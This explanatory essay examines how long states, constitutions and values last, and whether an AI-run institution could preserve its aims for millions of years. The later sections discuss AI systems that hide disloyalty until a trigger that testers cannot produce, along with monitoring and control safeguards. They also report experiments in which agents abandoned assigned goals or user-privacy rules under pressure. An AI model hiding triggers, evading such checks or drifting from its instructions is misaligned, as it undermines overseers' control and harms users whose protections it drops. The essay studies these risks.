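In Book VI of his *Histories*, Polybius explains how each form of government turns into the next. A good king's heirs grow up in luxury and become tyrants. The leading citizens overthrow them and rule well, but their sons become greedy oligarchs. The people then drive out the oligarchs and set up a democracy. Democracy works while some citizens still remember the oligarchs. Their grandchildren take equality and free speech for granted, the rich among them buy support, and the crowd gets used to living at other people's expense. Violence follows until one man takes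 control, and the sequence starts again. At each step, people inherit power without having lived through the abuses their elders fought.

Polybius thought that a constitution could slow this cycle by mixing forms of government. Rome's consuls resembled kings, its Senate was an aristocracy and its assemblies were democratic, and each could check the others. Even so, he expected Rome to decay once it had been supreme for long enough.

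Few real states have gone through Polybius's stages in order. He claimed only that someone who understood the cycle would seldom be wrong about which form of government came next, though they might misjudge when. Even that is too strong if states skip stages. Niccolò Machiavelli, who adopted the cycle in his *Discourses on Livy* in the early sixteenth century, noticed that hardly any state lasts long enough to go through it several times, because a better-organised neighbour usually takes it over during a weak period. He thought a state left alone might repeat the cycle for ever.

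The North African historian Ibn Khaldun made outsiders part of the cycle. In the *Muqaddimah* (1377), power comes from *asabiyya*, the solidarity of a group whose members will fight for one another. Hard life in the desert or mountains strengthens it, so such groups can conquer richer, settled states. The founders of the new dynasty stay tough and share power. In the second generation, one man keeps power for himself, and the rest get used to obeying. The third generation has completely forgotten the old life, so the ruler has to hire soldiers. He raises taxes to pay them even as the tax base shrinks. Ibn Khaldun allows about 40 years for each generation and 120 for the whole dynasty. Then a new group with strong asabiyya arrives.

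The Ottoman dynasty, which ruled for about six centuries, is the best-known exception. The anthropologist Ernest Gellner, in *Muslim Society* (1981), connected its survival with its use of slave soldiers and officials, who had no tribe to be loyal to. Ibn Khaldun explained at least some long-lived dynasties by saying that one that has lost its solidarity can survive past its usual span if nobody happens to attack it. His cycle would therefore stop, with a weak and corrupt dynasty still in place, wherever a ruler had no possible challengers.

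Turchin's structural-demographic theory, which builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, puts the cause inside society and tries to measure it. It works as a feedback loop:

1. Workers become more plentiful than jobs, and wages fall behind the growth of the economy.
2. Employers and landowners keep the difference, so there are more rich families, and more people compete for a number of elite positions that hardly grows.
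3. Some of those who miss out turn against the system and organise the discontented poor.
4. The state spends more while the rich resist taxes, so its debts rise and it struggles to keep order.
5. Revolt or civil war breaks out. It thins out the elite, labour becomes scarce again in societies where many people have died, wages recover, and the calm that follows allows the pressures to build once more.

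Turchin multiplies measures of popular distress, competition within the elite and the weakness of the state to get one index. If all three double, the index rises eightfold, but if one stays close to zero, the index stays low even if the other two rise. In *Secular Cycles* (2009), he and Sergey Nefedov find waves lasting roughly two to three centuries in the histories of Rome, England, France and Russia. Turchin thinks that a shorter cycle of about 50 years runs on top of these, because people who have lived through political violence want no more of it, but their children grow up without the memory.

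In a letter to *Nature* in February 2010, Turchin forecast that the next decade would bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe. American wages were stagnating, inequality and public debt were rising, and more people were earning advanced degrees than the economy could absorb. Violence in the United States had also peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak was due around 2020. He added that governments could still avert the instability, for example with more progressive taxes.

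He and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast in *The 2010 Structural-Demographic Forecast for the 2010–2020 Decade* (2020). Using an international archive of event counts from newspaper reports, they found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen sharply in the United States, Britain and several other large western European countries. They concluded that the forecast had been right.

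Turchin's forecast was a success, since he published the date and direction ten years ahead, but it is modest evidence for a cycle. He didn't specify in his letter how large a rise would count, and he was one of the two people who scored the forecast. Three earlier peaks are very few to infer a cycle from, and the peak expected around 1820 never came. The pandemic and the police killing of George Floyd also contributed to the unrest of 2020. Turchin replies that his theory concerns the build-up of pressure and leaves the trigger to chance. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test on any single case. Historians quoted in Laura Spinney's *Human Cycles* (2012), a feature in *Nature*, were more sceptical of the whole approach and said that most of their profession had given up looking for general laws.

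In *End Times* (2023), Turchin describes elites who defused a crisis by giving up some of their gains, as he thinks American elites did around the time of the New Deal. This worked for a few decades, until wages began to lag again in the 1970s. On his account, stability lasts as long as each new generation of the elite chooses restraint.

All three cycles depend on generations replacing one another, and this is where new technology could affect them most. Heirs forget what founders learned, and the children of people who fought a civil war don't fear the next one. Fukuyama argues that political change generally depends on old people dying, and he opposes life extension partly for this reason. He mentioned Castro and Franco to Walker as leaders who outlasted their political time. If rulers stopped dying, or if machines that never forgot ruled instead, Polybius's cause of decay would disappear.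 Turchin's would partly remain, since wages and debt could still move as before. But a government that no longer needed human soldiers and police might have little to fear from its own people, however high Turchin's index rose.

### Popper's argument against prediction

Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks theories of final stages and of cycles alike. "Historicism" is his name for the view that social science should find the laws of history and use them to predict its course. The preface gives the argument in five steps:

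1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no theory of history can support predictions in the way that theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism has the wrong aim.

Popper's argument depends on its second step, that no one can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. If someone could state today what science will discover next year, he reasons, science would have discovered it today. He also argues that no predictor, whether a person or a machine, can work out all its own future results in advance, because it could finish the calculation only by reaching those results. The same limit applies to a whole society treated as one large predictor.

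People can forecast some kinds of technical progress. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and for decades it did. Because he was forecasting a quantity, he didn't need to know the ideas that would keep it growing or what people would do with the chips. Fukuyama had less success forecasting the effects of technology. In the 1990s he led a study group on how new technologies would affect politics, and he told Walker that he had expected biotechnology to matter more than the internet, which turned out far more disruptive than he had imagined.

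The argument also applies to theories of cycles, because the cycles depend on science even if the greed and forgetfulness behind them don't. Firearms took away much of the advantage that Ibn Khaldun's nomads had over settled states, and contraception and modern farming have weakened the link between population and wages that drove Turchin's older examples. These cycles are closer to what Popper called trends, which last only as long as the circumstances that produce them, than to laws, which hold wherever their conditions are met.

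If knowledge is still growing, Popper's argument also nearly rules out predicting that change will stop. Anyone who says that an order will last must be claiming that no future discovery will upset it, and that is a claim about discoveries nobody has made. An institution might be able to absorb whatever people discover, just as a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without anyone predicting next month's weather, provided that the weather stays within the range the heating can handle. But to be sure of this, one would need to know the range of possible discoveries, and according to Popper's second step, we cannot predict how knowledge will grow.

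Popper's argument applies only while knowledge keeps growing. He describes how someone could halt scientific progress by closing or controlling the laboratories, suppressing journals and conferences, then universities and books, and in the end speech. He has no objection to conditional predictions, so he could accept that if a government suppressed all inquiry, the order would be much less likely to change. That prediction leaves open whether any government will do so.

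Science might also stop because nothing important remained to find, though people in such a society could hardly be certain of that. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the great underlying principles of physics had probably been established, and relativity and quantum theory arrived within the next few decades. Still, Popper's conclusion concerns what people can know in advance, so an order could be final even if nobody living in it could show that it was.

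The same reasoning counts against confidence in endless change. Anyone who says that some discovery will eventually overturn every possible order is also making a claim about knowledge that nobody has yet. Popper was arguing against people who claimed scientific authority for their predictions, and a forecaster can give odds without claiming that authority. But those odds should allow for discoveries that could make an order much stronger or much weaker than any in the historical record.

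## How long have states, constitutions and dominant values lasted?

How long past orders lasted is a starting point for estimating how long a new one is likely to last. Historians have dated the beginnings and ends of hundreds of states, and researchers have studied those dates with survival analysis, a method also used to study deaths in biology and breakdowns in engineering.

A survival curve shows the share of a group that survives to each age, and its shape shows how the hazard rate changes with age. If the hazard is constant, the same fraction of the survivors is lost in each equal stretch of time, so if half the states fall in their first two centuries, half of the rest fall in the next two. If the hazard rises with age, as it does in humans, the curve drops sharply after a certain age, and hardly anyone lives to several times the average lifespan. If the hazard falls with age, the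 curve flattens into a long tail, and the oldest members face the lowest risk.

### Empires and states

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that the lifespans of 41 ancient empires, from Egypt's Old Kingdom to the Turkic empires of the sixth century AD, fitted a constant hazard with an average of 220 years. An empire that had stood for four centuries was no more likely to fall in the next year than one that had stood for forty years. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the test on 168 empires from the last five thousand years and found a similar curve, with an average of 298 years and a median of 210. A constant hazard with that average predicts that about six of the 168 would last a thousand years, and at least five did. The fit is a little weaker evidence than it looks, because Ciliberti took the average from the same data he tested. He also points out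 that passing the test only means there was no significant evidence against a constant hazard.

An empire's measured lifespan depends on where one empire is taken to end and the next to begin. Ciliberti counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but every Chinese dynasty separately. Arbesman's list, which Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reproduces, counts Rome and Byzantium separately, at 400 and 350 years. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasts 1,000 years on that list and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's data.

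In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then stayed high and roughly level. They found this pattern in two databases, one of 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and another of 291, as described in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). They suggest that states may lose resilience as they damage their environment, become more complex and unequal, or let elites extract too much. A weakened state should also recover more slowly from each shock. This seems to have happened to the Pueblo farmers of what is now the south-western United States, whose recoveries became slower with each crisis, in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285.

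Part of the disagreement may come from when each study starts counting a state's age. Arbesman's list dates each empire from its "adulthood", so it may leave out much of the early period in which Scheffer and colleagues found that states were at low risk of ending. But that low risk could partly reflect missing data, because short-lived states leave fewer traces and a database that misses them will make young states look safer than they were. *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025) maps more than 1,600 political entities but, with rare exceptions, includes only those that lasted at least 50 years. *Cliophysics* studied modern African states, for which the records are better, and found that in some of them the risk of a change of regime starts high, flattens out and later rises again.

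Whether Ciliberti or Scheffer and colleagues are right hardly matters for the very long run. At Ciliberti's average, an empire has about a one in 370 trillion chance of lasting 10,000 years, and a hazard that rises for two centuries before levelling off doesn't improve those odds. If a sizeable minority of past states had been far sturdier than the rest, the fragile ones would have ended first, and the average hazard among the survivors would have fallen with age. Neither Ciliberti nor Scheffer and colleagues find such a fall, so very durable states were probably rare or absent.

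Resilience notes that the end of a state can range from a new ruling elite to a full collapse in which government and written records disappear. If an order is defined by how people live rather than who rules them, many of these state "deaths" would not count as the end of one.

### Constitutions and democracies

National constitutions have lasted only 17 years on average since 1789, according to *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, a paper by the political scientists Zachary Elkins and James Melton and the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg. Their book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, is the main study of the subject. Published descriptions of it differ on whether half of all constitutions last more than 19 years or more than 9, the figure on the publisher's page. The gap may come from how one treats constitutions still in force. Averaging only those that have ended gives a low figure,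 while survival analysis also counts how long current ones have lasted so far.

If all constitutions faced the same constant risk of ending and lasted 17 years on average, only two or three in 900 would reach the age of 100. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), citing a paper by Ginsburg and Melton, reports that 14 of about 900 had done so by 2014. Many of the others were still too young to have reached 100. So some constitutions seem much sturdier than others. Elkins and colleagues find that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions and that ambitious leaders are a main threat. Constitutions tend to last longer when many groups helped to adopt them, when they are specific, and when they are easy to amend. Ginsburg and Melton credit the two-century survival of Norway's constitution mostly to how easy it is to change. As in the earlier case of the amended laws,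 the procedure lasts because the content can change.

A democracy's risk of collapse seems to depend on its country's income per person. In *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), the political scientist Adam Przeworski and three co-authors followed 135 countries from 1950 to 1990. They estimated that a democracy would last about 8 years on average in a country with an income below $1,000 per person, 33 years between $2,000 and $4,000, and 100 years between $4,000 and $6,000 (in 1985 dollars). No democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, at $6,055, and they concluded that democracies above this level could be expected to last forever. Fukuyama's $6,000 threshold for democratic demands is close to this one, but Przeworski thought that growth only protects existing democracies and does not create new ones.

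Forty years of data can't show whether democracies above the income threshold last for ever or only about as long as an ancient empire. Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), counted 32 democracies that had spent a combined 736 years above the threshold without one failure. If the risk of failure were 0.4% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 736 years, and a democracy facing that risk would last 250 years on average.

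More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's annual survey, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 31 liberal democracies at the end of 2025, down from 45 in 2009. They define a liberal democracy as one with free elections, and with courts and a legislature that can restrain the government. Only 7% of the world's people live in one. They now classify Hungary, which is far richer than Argentina was in 1976, as an electoral autocracy, and they have moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy. Przeworski's team used a narrower test. They judged that a democracy had died, roughly, when the people in power no longer had to win contested elections, so the American case would not refute their finding and the Hungarian one might not either.

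How far democracy has declined depends on whether one averages across countries or people. The level for the average country is back to that of 1995, but for the average person it is back to that of 1978, because large countries such as India have declined. Reclassifying a single country can also change the totals. If the United States were still classed as a liberal democracy, the share of people living in liberal democracies would be about 11% rather than 7%. The scores also depend on expert judgement, and the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little global decline in the decade before 2020. Even by V-Dem's figures, the world has 87 democracies of some kind, up from 36 fifty years ago.

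This evidence weakens the idea that democracy is permanent once a rich country adopts it. In most of the countries where democracy is declining, foreign invasion was not the cause. The evidence cannot show whether liberal democracy will recover.

### What has outlasted states

Judaism, Hinduism and Buddhism are all more than 2,000 years old and have lasted longer than almost every empire in the datasets. Legal traditions can last nearly as long. Justinian's lawyers compiled Roman law in the 530s, scholars in Bologna revived it around 1100, and courts in parts of Germany applied a version of it until a new civil code took effect in 1900. In China, where dynasties seldom lasted much longer than 300 years, emperors chose officials by examination for about 1,300 years, with interruptions, until 1905.

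In these cases, a text, a name or a practice often lasts while the values attached to it change. The Catholic Church condemned lending at interest in the Middle Ages and now accepts it. These traditions are also the survivors of a much larger group. Manichaeism, for example, once had followers from North Africa to China but died out. No religion or legal tradition has ever governed the whole world, so the age of these traditions is better evidence that values can survive changes in the prevailing order than that values can prevent such changes.

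Economists have looked for persistence that people might not notice. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012) that German towns whose people murdered Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 also had more antisemitic violence and more Nazi votes in the 1920s. Melissa Dell (2010) studied the *mita*, a system under which Spain forced Andean communities to send men to the mines between 1573 and 1812. She found that households in the affected districts of Peru were still about a quarter poorer than those just across the old boundary. In its review of work on early states, *Multiple steady statehood* mentions a finding that countries where states formed earlier are less democratic today.

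Morgan Kelly, in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), argued that much of this literature could be a statistical mistake. Places near each other tend to be alike, so data from 200 neighbouring districts may contain no more information than data from 20 unrelated ones. A test that treats all 200 as independent will find strong links between things that merely happen to vary across the same map. Kelly checked 27 published studies by replacing the historical cause with random numbers that change gradually from place to place. In most of the studies, this noise often fitted the modern outcomes better than the real history did.

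Researchers can reduce the problem Kelly raises by comparing nearby places that differ mainly in their history, as Dell did along the mita boundary. Matching nearby German towns serves the same purpose. A smooth regional pattern can't so easily explain an abrupt change at a boundary, though the boundary may follow some older difference. Researchers can also look for how the past had its effect. Dell points to fewer roads and less secure property in the old mita districts. Kelly's criticism seems most damaging to studies that compare whole countries or continents and find a single strong correlation.

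Even the persistence that survives this criticism is limited. Peru went from Spanish colony to independent republic and through many constitutions while the effects of the mita lingered, so this is path dependence without a settled order. Persistence can also fade. Voigtländer and Voth found less continuity in German towns with more trade or immigration. If contact with outsiders erodes local values, a worldwide culture might keep its values longer because it has no outsiders, but evidence from German towns can't test this.

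### How much does succession matter?

A regime can change course when its leader dies, because the successor may want something else. In a 2008 essay on totalitarianism, which Forethought cites, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. The timing of major changes in both countries supports him. Stalin died in 1953, and Khrushchev denounced him in 1956. Mao died in 1976, and within about two years Deng Xiaoping was turning China towards markets. Gorbachev came to power after three elderly Soviet leaders died between 1982 and 1985, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991.

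The philosopher Anders Sandberg estimated that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, which seems to point the other way. He had not yet published the analysis when Finnveden and colleagues cited it.

Both can be right, because most dictators lose power in other ways before they would die naturally. A dictator who each year has a 7% chance of falling to rivals and a 3% chance of dying naturally would rule for 10 years on average, or about 14 without natural death. If he had crushed nearly all opposition, so that his yearly risk of overthrow was only 0.5%, he would average about 29 years, roughly as long as Stalin ruled, with the same 3% risk of natural death, and 200 without it. These rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Sandberg's figure describes the typical dictator, but a forecast about lasting orders should give much more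 weight to the few secure ones, whose rule is limited mainly by natural death.

Studies of monarchs partly fit this picture. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911 ended at a constant rate, with half over within ten years. If old age were the usual cause, one would expect the rate to rise during a reign, since the risk of dying rises with age. *Survival and longevity of European rulers* reports that rulers in western and northern Europe lived longer after 1354 but did not reign longer, because they also took the throne at an older age. But those heirs waited longer because their predecessors died later. If rulers did not die of age, heirs might wait indefinitely, so these reigns are weak evidence about a world without ageing.

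Succession also changes some features of an order but not others. Deng reversed much of Mao's economic policy but kept the Communist Party in power. In North Korea, power has passed from father to son twice with the system largely intact. A ruler who never died would probably do more to keep particular policies and beliefs fixed than to keep the same group in charge.

### Could AI remove the causes?

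Finnveden and colleagues argue that past instability is not strong evidence against very stable orders after AGI, because the main causes of it might disappear. They consider four:

| Cause of instability | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign states | Spain and its local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government |
| Ageing and death | A new leader drops the old leader's policies | Medicine that ends ageing, or AI systems in charge |
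| Inventions that favour new values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Technological maturity, or one coalition too dominant for any invention to matter |
| Rebellion from within | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop it | Loyal AI systems in place of soldiers and police |

History offers some support for the idea that a cause of change can go away. About half of the countries that existed in 1816 are gone, as the political scientist Tanisha Fazal pointed out in *State Death* (2007), but states have rarely disappeared since 1945. Conquest went from a common way for states to end to an unusual one within a lifetime, without AI. Governments have kept falling, though, even as their countries' borders have become safer.

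This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic. If the four causes contribute equally to an average life of 300 years, removing one raises the average to 400, removing two raises it to 600, and removing three raises it to 1,200. Removing all four eliminates the limit only if there is no fifth cause. A fifth cause that struck once in 10,000 years on average would have been very hard to notice among 168 empires, but it would end any order that had escaped the other four, usually within a few tens of thousands of years. Finnveden and colleagues say that their list isn't exhaustive. It doesn't separately include environmental damage, growing complexity or inequality, which Scheffer and colleagues suspect play a role, though some of these might work by causing rebellions.

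A state without rivals might still collapse from within. In the computer simulation of *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, neighbours annex about 70% of states, and the rest collapse through the competition among elites that Turchin describes. The largest empires, which few neighbours can invade, all collapse from within. This is partly because the model's rules make all agrarian states prone to that kind of collapse. Ancient Egypt points the same way. Deserts and sea protected it better than most states of its time, and Arbesman's list gives its Old, Middle and New Kingdoms 500, 300 and 500 years, against an average of 220. Isolation may have roughly doubled how long an Egyptian order lasted, but none was permanent, and the Old Kingdom broke up with no invader threatening it.

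Better technology hasn't obviously helped empires last longer either. Between Egypt's Old Kingdom and the sixth century AD, rulers gained iron weapons, cavalry, coinage, paved roads and much better record-keeping. Yet Discover found that later empires on Arbesman's list tended to be slightly shorter-lived, with a correlation of −0.23. With only 41 empires, that could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a large improvement. One explanation is that rivals and rebels got the same tools. Ciliberti mentions the "Red Queen" effect, a term from biology for competitors having to keep adapting just to hold their place.

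This seems the best reason to doubt that AI will be different. For that doubt to be wrong, an order would have to use AI to get so far ahead of every possible challenger that later improvements no longer mattered. Past rulers never managed this for long, but they had to rely on people who could change sides. If an army of AI systems could not change sides, its ruler would have an advantage that no emperor on either list had, and the emperors' constant hazard would be a poor guide to how long that ruler's order would last.

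The four conditions also depend on one another. A world government has no foreign enemies only while it stays in one piece. If it split, its parts would be foreign states to each other, and it would also lose its dominance over inventors. Anyone who leaves all four causes of collapse out of the calculation is therefore assuming that the arrangement preventing them will last. But while it did last, several causes of collapse would be absent at once, which has not been true of any past state.

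The record should therefore affect a forecast rather indirectly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will remove every serious cause of collapse, and that otherwise an order will last about 300 years, as empires did. They should put the chance that an order lasts 10,000 years at about 30%, nearly all of it from the case in which AI removes those causes. More data on how long past states lasted would hardly change that figure, but a better explanation of why the most durable ones fell could change it a lot. Historians agree much less about those explanations than about the dates.

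## Could one dominant institution run by AI keep its aims for millions of years?

A ruler could depend on an army of AI systems only while the systems stayed loyal. The most detailed argument that they could stay loyal for a very long time is in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create one dominant institution and give it the means to defend itself. They argue that it could then pursue almost any aim for at least millions of years, in three steps:

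1. AGI would allow the institution to record complicated aims in detail and store them without loss.
2. The institution could build AI systems that shared those aims and went on sharing them.
3. Its uncontested power would let it survive disasters, rebellions and most other threats.

MacAskill illustrates the argument with a constitution. Its founders train an AGI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it. They give it control of the police and army and store copies of it in many places. As the working systems learn and change, the institution reloads the original AGI to check them. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

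### Storing the aims

Written laws are a poor record of what their writers wanted. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas created by modern technology, because they recorded too little of their thinking. A stored mind could answer such questions. If engineers learn to run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer (whole-brain emulation), the institution's founders could leave copies of themselves. Otherwise, they could talk through thousands of difficult cases with an AGI until it understood their aims, then store the AGI. Finnveden and colleagues think either method could preserve aims as different as keeping decisions democratic, enforcing a ban on certain weapons, and honouring a particular religion.

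A computer stores a mind as a long string of ones and zeros, and stray radiation or ageing parts occasionally flip one of these bits. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. Suppose each copy has a one-in-100-billion chance of flipping each day and the computer resets the copies daily. Over a billion years, an unprotected bit would flip three or four times on average. With three copies of each bit, a petabyte of data (about 8 million billion bits) would end up with roughly 900,000 errors. With five copies, the chance of even one error in the whole petabyte would be about 1 in 34,000.

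More efficient codes need much less extra space than this. Computers can protect calculations similarly, by running each part on several machines and using the most common answer. The redundancy needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion doubles it.

These methods all assume that errors happen independently. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution also needs copies in distant places. Suppose it has ten sites, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and it rebuilds any that fail at the end of the year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01^10, or 10^−20. Now suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year of an event that destroys all ten at once. That event is 100 trillion times more likely than ten separate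 failures in the same year. It gives the institution a 63% chance of losing everything within a million years, and adding an eleventh site exposed to the same event would make almost no difference.

Adding copies therefore protects the record against independent failures, but a single cause could still make every copy fail, such as a worldwide disaster, a successful attack, a shared design fault, or a decision by the institution itself. The sites also need power and spare parts, so the record will last only as long as something competent maintains them.

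### Building systems that share the aims

The alignment problem is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and nobody has solved it for advanced AI. Finnveden and colleagues count a system as aligned if it is at least as good at pursuing the institution's goal as a very capable and motivated human, and if its failures are honest mistakes rather than sabotage.

They think a lasting institution would need only an easier version of the problem:

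- AI at about the human level would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence.
- The institution could use slow and expensive methods, because it could forbid anyone else to run faster, less reliable systems.
- The AI's values would only have to be close to the founders' own. A founder might prefer one slightly imperfect handover to an AGI over hundreds of imperfect handovers between human generations.

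The second of these points assumes that the institution is already dominant. If a country became dominant by racing ahead with powerful AI, it would have had to trust those systems before it had time for the slow methods. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They write that if companies deploy AGI widely before anyone has solved alignment, there may be no time to solve it afterwards, and the likely result is a world ruled by misaligned AI. They don't consider whether that world would be stable.

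The institution could catch many disloyal AI systems by running copies of them through thousands of simulated crises. But a disloyal system could wait for a signal that the testers can't produce, such as the two prime factors of a particular enormous number. The system could check the factors with one multiplication, but the testers might have no computer powerful enough to find them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest putting a system under supervision whenever it meets an input of this kind, or examining its internal computations for hidden plans. Nobody can yet reliably examine a large AI system in this way, but they think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices could eventually build AGI that was transparent enough.

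### Learning without changing sides

Error correction ensures that a computer carries out its program correctly, but an AI's goals could still change as it learns, even if its program runs without error. If the AI kept its goals in a separate file, the institution could protect that file and let everything else change. Human values seem instead to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, so new experience can alter them, and the same may be true of AGI.

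The meaning of a goal can also shift while its wording stays the same. Suppose the founders tell an AI to protect the country's citizens, and people later learn to copy and merge their minds. The AI would have to decide whether a copy is a citizen, and whether merging two citizens kills one of them. Neither answer clearly follows from what the founders wanted.

Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can in principle live forever, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but its owners keep changing it, and it gradually stops working properly. These examples show that we can't infer that an AI will keep its values just because it cannot die. They are weaker evidence that an institution would change even if it tried hard to stay the same. A firm changes partly because new people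 replace its founders, and it cannot bring the founders back to consult them. An old program usually fails because the machines and programs around it have changed, and it often still works if someone recreates its original environment. A stored AGI could likewise keep its values perfectly while switched off, but keeping them becomes difficult when the institution uses it in a world its founders never saw.

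Finnveden and colleagues therefore try to show that the institution could stay on course even if its individual AI systems sometimes drifted. They propose several safeguards:

- For any important decision, the institution starts up a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no time to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know.
- It does this with many copies, giving them the facts and arguments in different orders. If their answers depend on the order, something has gone wrong.
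- Less informed copies supervise more experienced ones and can veto their actions.
- Most systems return regularly to an earlier, well-tested state.
- Several systems do the same work independently, and the majority decides.

(Some of these methods would be cruel if the AI systems could suffer. Finnveden and colleagues include them partly because unscrupulous rulers might use them anyway.)

Votes help in the same way extra storage sites do. If nine systems each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging a case, the majority gets it wrong only about once in 30,000 cases. But suppose one case in 1,000 triggers a flaw that all nine share. The majority is then wrong about once in 1,000 cases, and adding more systems with the same flaw would barely lower that rate.

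Such a flaw might never be found. Suppose an institution exists to create as much happiness as possible, and one of its AIs finds an argument for a new kind of mind that seems to be twice as happy for the same energy. The argument is wrong, but a weakness in how all the institution's AIs reason makes it convincing to the supervisors too. Restoring the original AI doesn't help, because it has the same weakness. The institution would then replace the minds it was meant to create with something else, while still passing every check for changes in its values.

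An institution could protect itself by using AIs of different designs, which would be less likely to share a flaw. But different designs might also interpret the original aims differently, and the institution would need a way to settle their disagreements. Finnveden and colleagues lean towards a central group of interpreters whose judgements the other systems follow. This prevents distant parts of the institution from adopting different interpretations, but any error the interpreters made would spread to every part. Finnveden and colleagues suggest requiring several sets of interpreters to agree before anyone acts on their rulings, which protects against an error in one set but not an error they all share.

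Tomasik also doubts that one set of aims would last, because an advanced society might consist of many AIs that interact in complicated ways, with no single set of goals. Its government's values would then change as the mix of AIs changed, much as an elected government's values follow the electorate. If the system were chaotic, so that tiny differences could grow into large ones, it would be even harder to keep stable. Restoring one old mind would not restore the society around it. This seems a good reason to expect values to drift if nobody works to preserve them. It is less persuasive against an institution that chooses its own interpreters and builds every other system to obey them, and Tomasik himself thinks that a central government could enforce conformity more easily in a digital society than in a human one.

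His doubt about self-improvement is harder to answer. A less intelligent system may be unable to tell whether a more intelligent one shares its goals, and he suspects that the more freely a system can learn, the less anyone can prove about it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest improving AI in small steps and having many fast checkers examine each slightly smarter system. Even if every step passed its checks, the original AI might be unable to understand a system a thousand steps ahead of it, and the risk of a mistake would accumulate with each step.

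The institution could avoid that problem by never improving its AI. It could also stop any inquiry that might change its values. If an argument kept producing disagreement among the copies, the institution could settle for a safe but second-best decision and train simple AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from the copies. Incoherent values could survive this way, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence.

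Banning philosophy while allowing technology to advance would be difficult, because new technologies raise philosophical questions, as the example of copied citizens shows. The filter would also have to recognise bad arguments that the institution's best minds find convincing. The institution could solve both problems by halting technology too, so that it never met a dilemma its founders had not considered. But if it halted technology too early, it might be unable to leave the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

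At the opposite extreme, an institution might let its AIs think freely about ethics. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that all such institutions might eventually reach similar conclusions, for instance because there are moral truths to discover. If so, the institutions could still be very stable, but they could not preserve every aim their founders might choose.

### Tests on current AI agents

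Researchers have recently begun to measure whether AI agents keep to a goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. They then used news stories and emails from colleagues to press the models towards the other goal, without ordering them to change. The drift score measured how much less of its budget a model put into stocks that suited its assigned goal than it did without the pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gave a score of 0.2.

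When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was to cut emissions. More forceful instructions reduced drift in every case. In the hardest setting, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. All four models drifted to some extent, partly, it seemed, because they increasingly copied earlier patterns as the record grew longer.

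A year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test over 30 simulated quarters in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found almost no drift in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already moved away from its original goal. Several continued in the wrong direction, and others recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the trading experiments.

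A restored original could inherit drift in the same way when the institution consults it. It has no information about what has happened since its creation, so the institution has to brief it, and the systems that write the briefing may have drifted. The models that inherited GPT-4o-mini's drift had also done nothing wrong before they read its record. Giving several copies different briefings might expose the problem, but only if the briefings didn't all come from the same corrupted history.

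Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule to follow over 12 programming tasks, while comments in the code argued against it. When told to put speed before security, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. When told to put security before speed, it hardly ever drifted. The researchers infer that models more readily abandon instructions that conflict with values they learned in training. If so, an institution would do better to train its aims into an AI than to give them as instructions. But training doesn't guarantee that the aims will last, since another model, Grok Code Fast 1, gave up protecting users' privacy when comments in the code said that more data would be useful.

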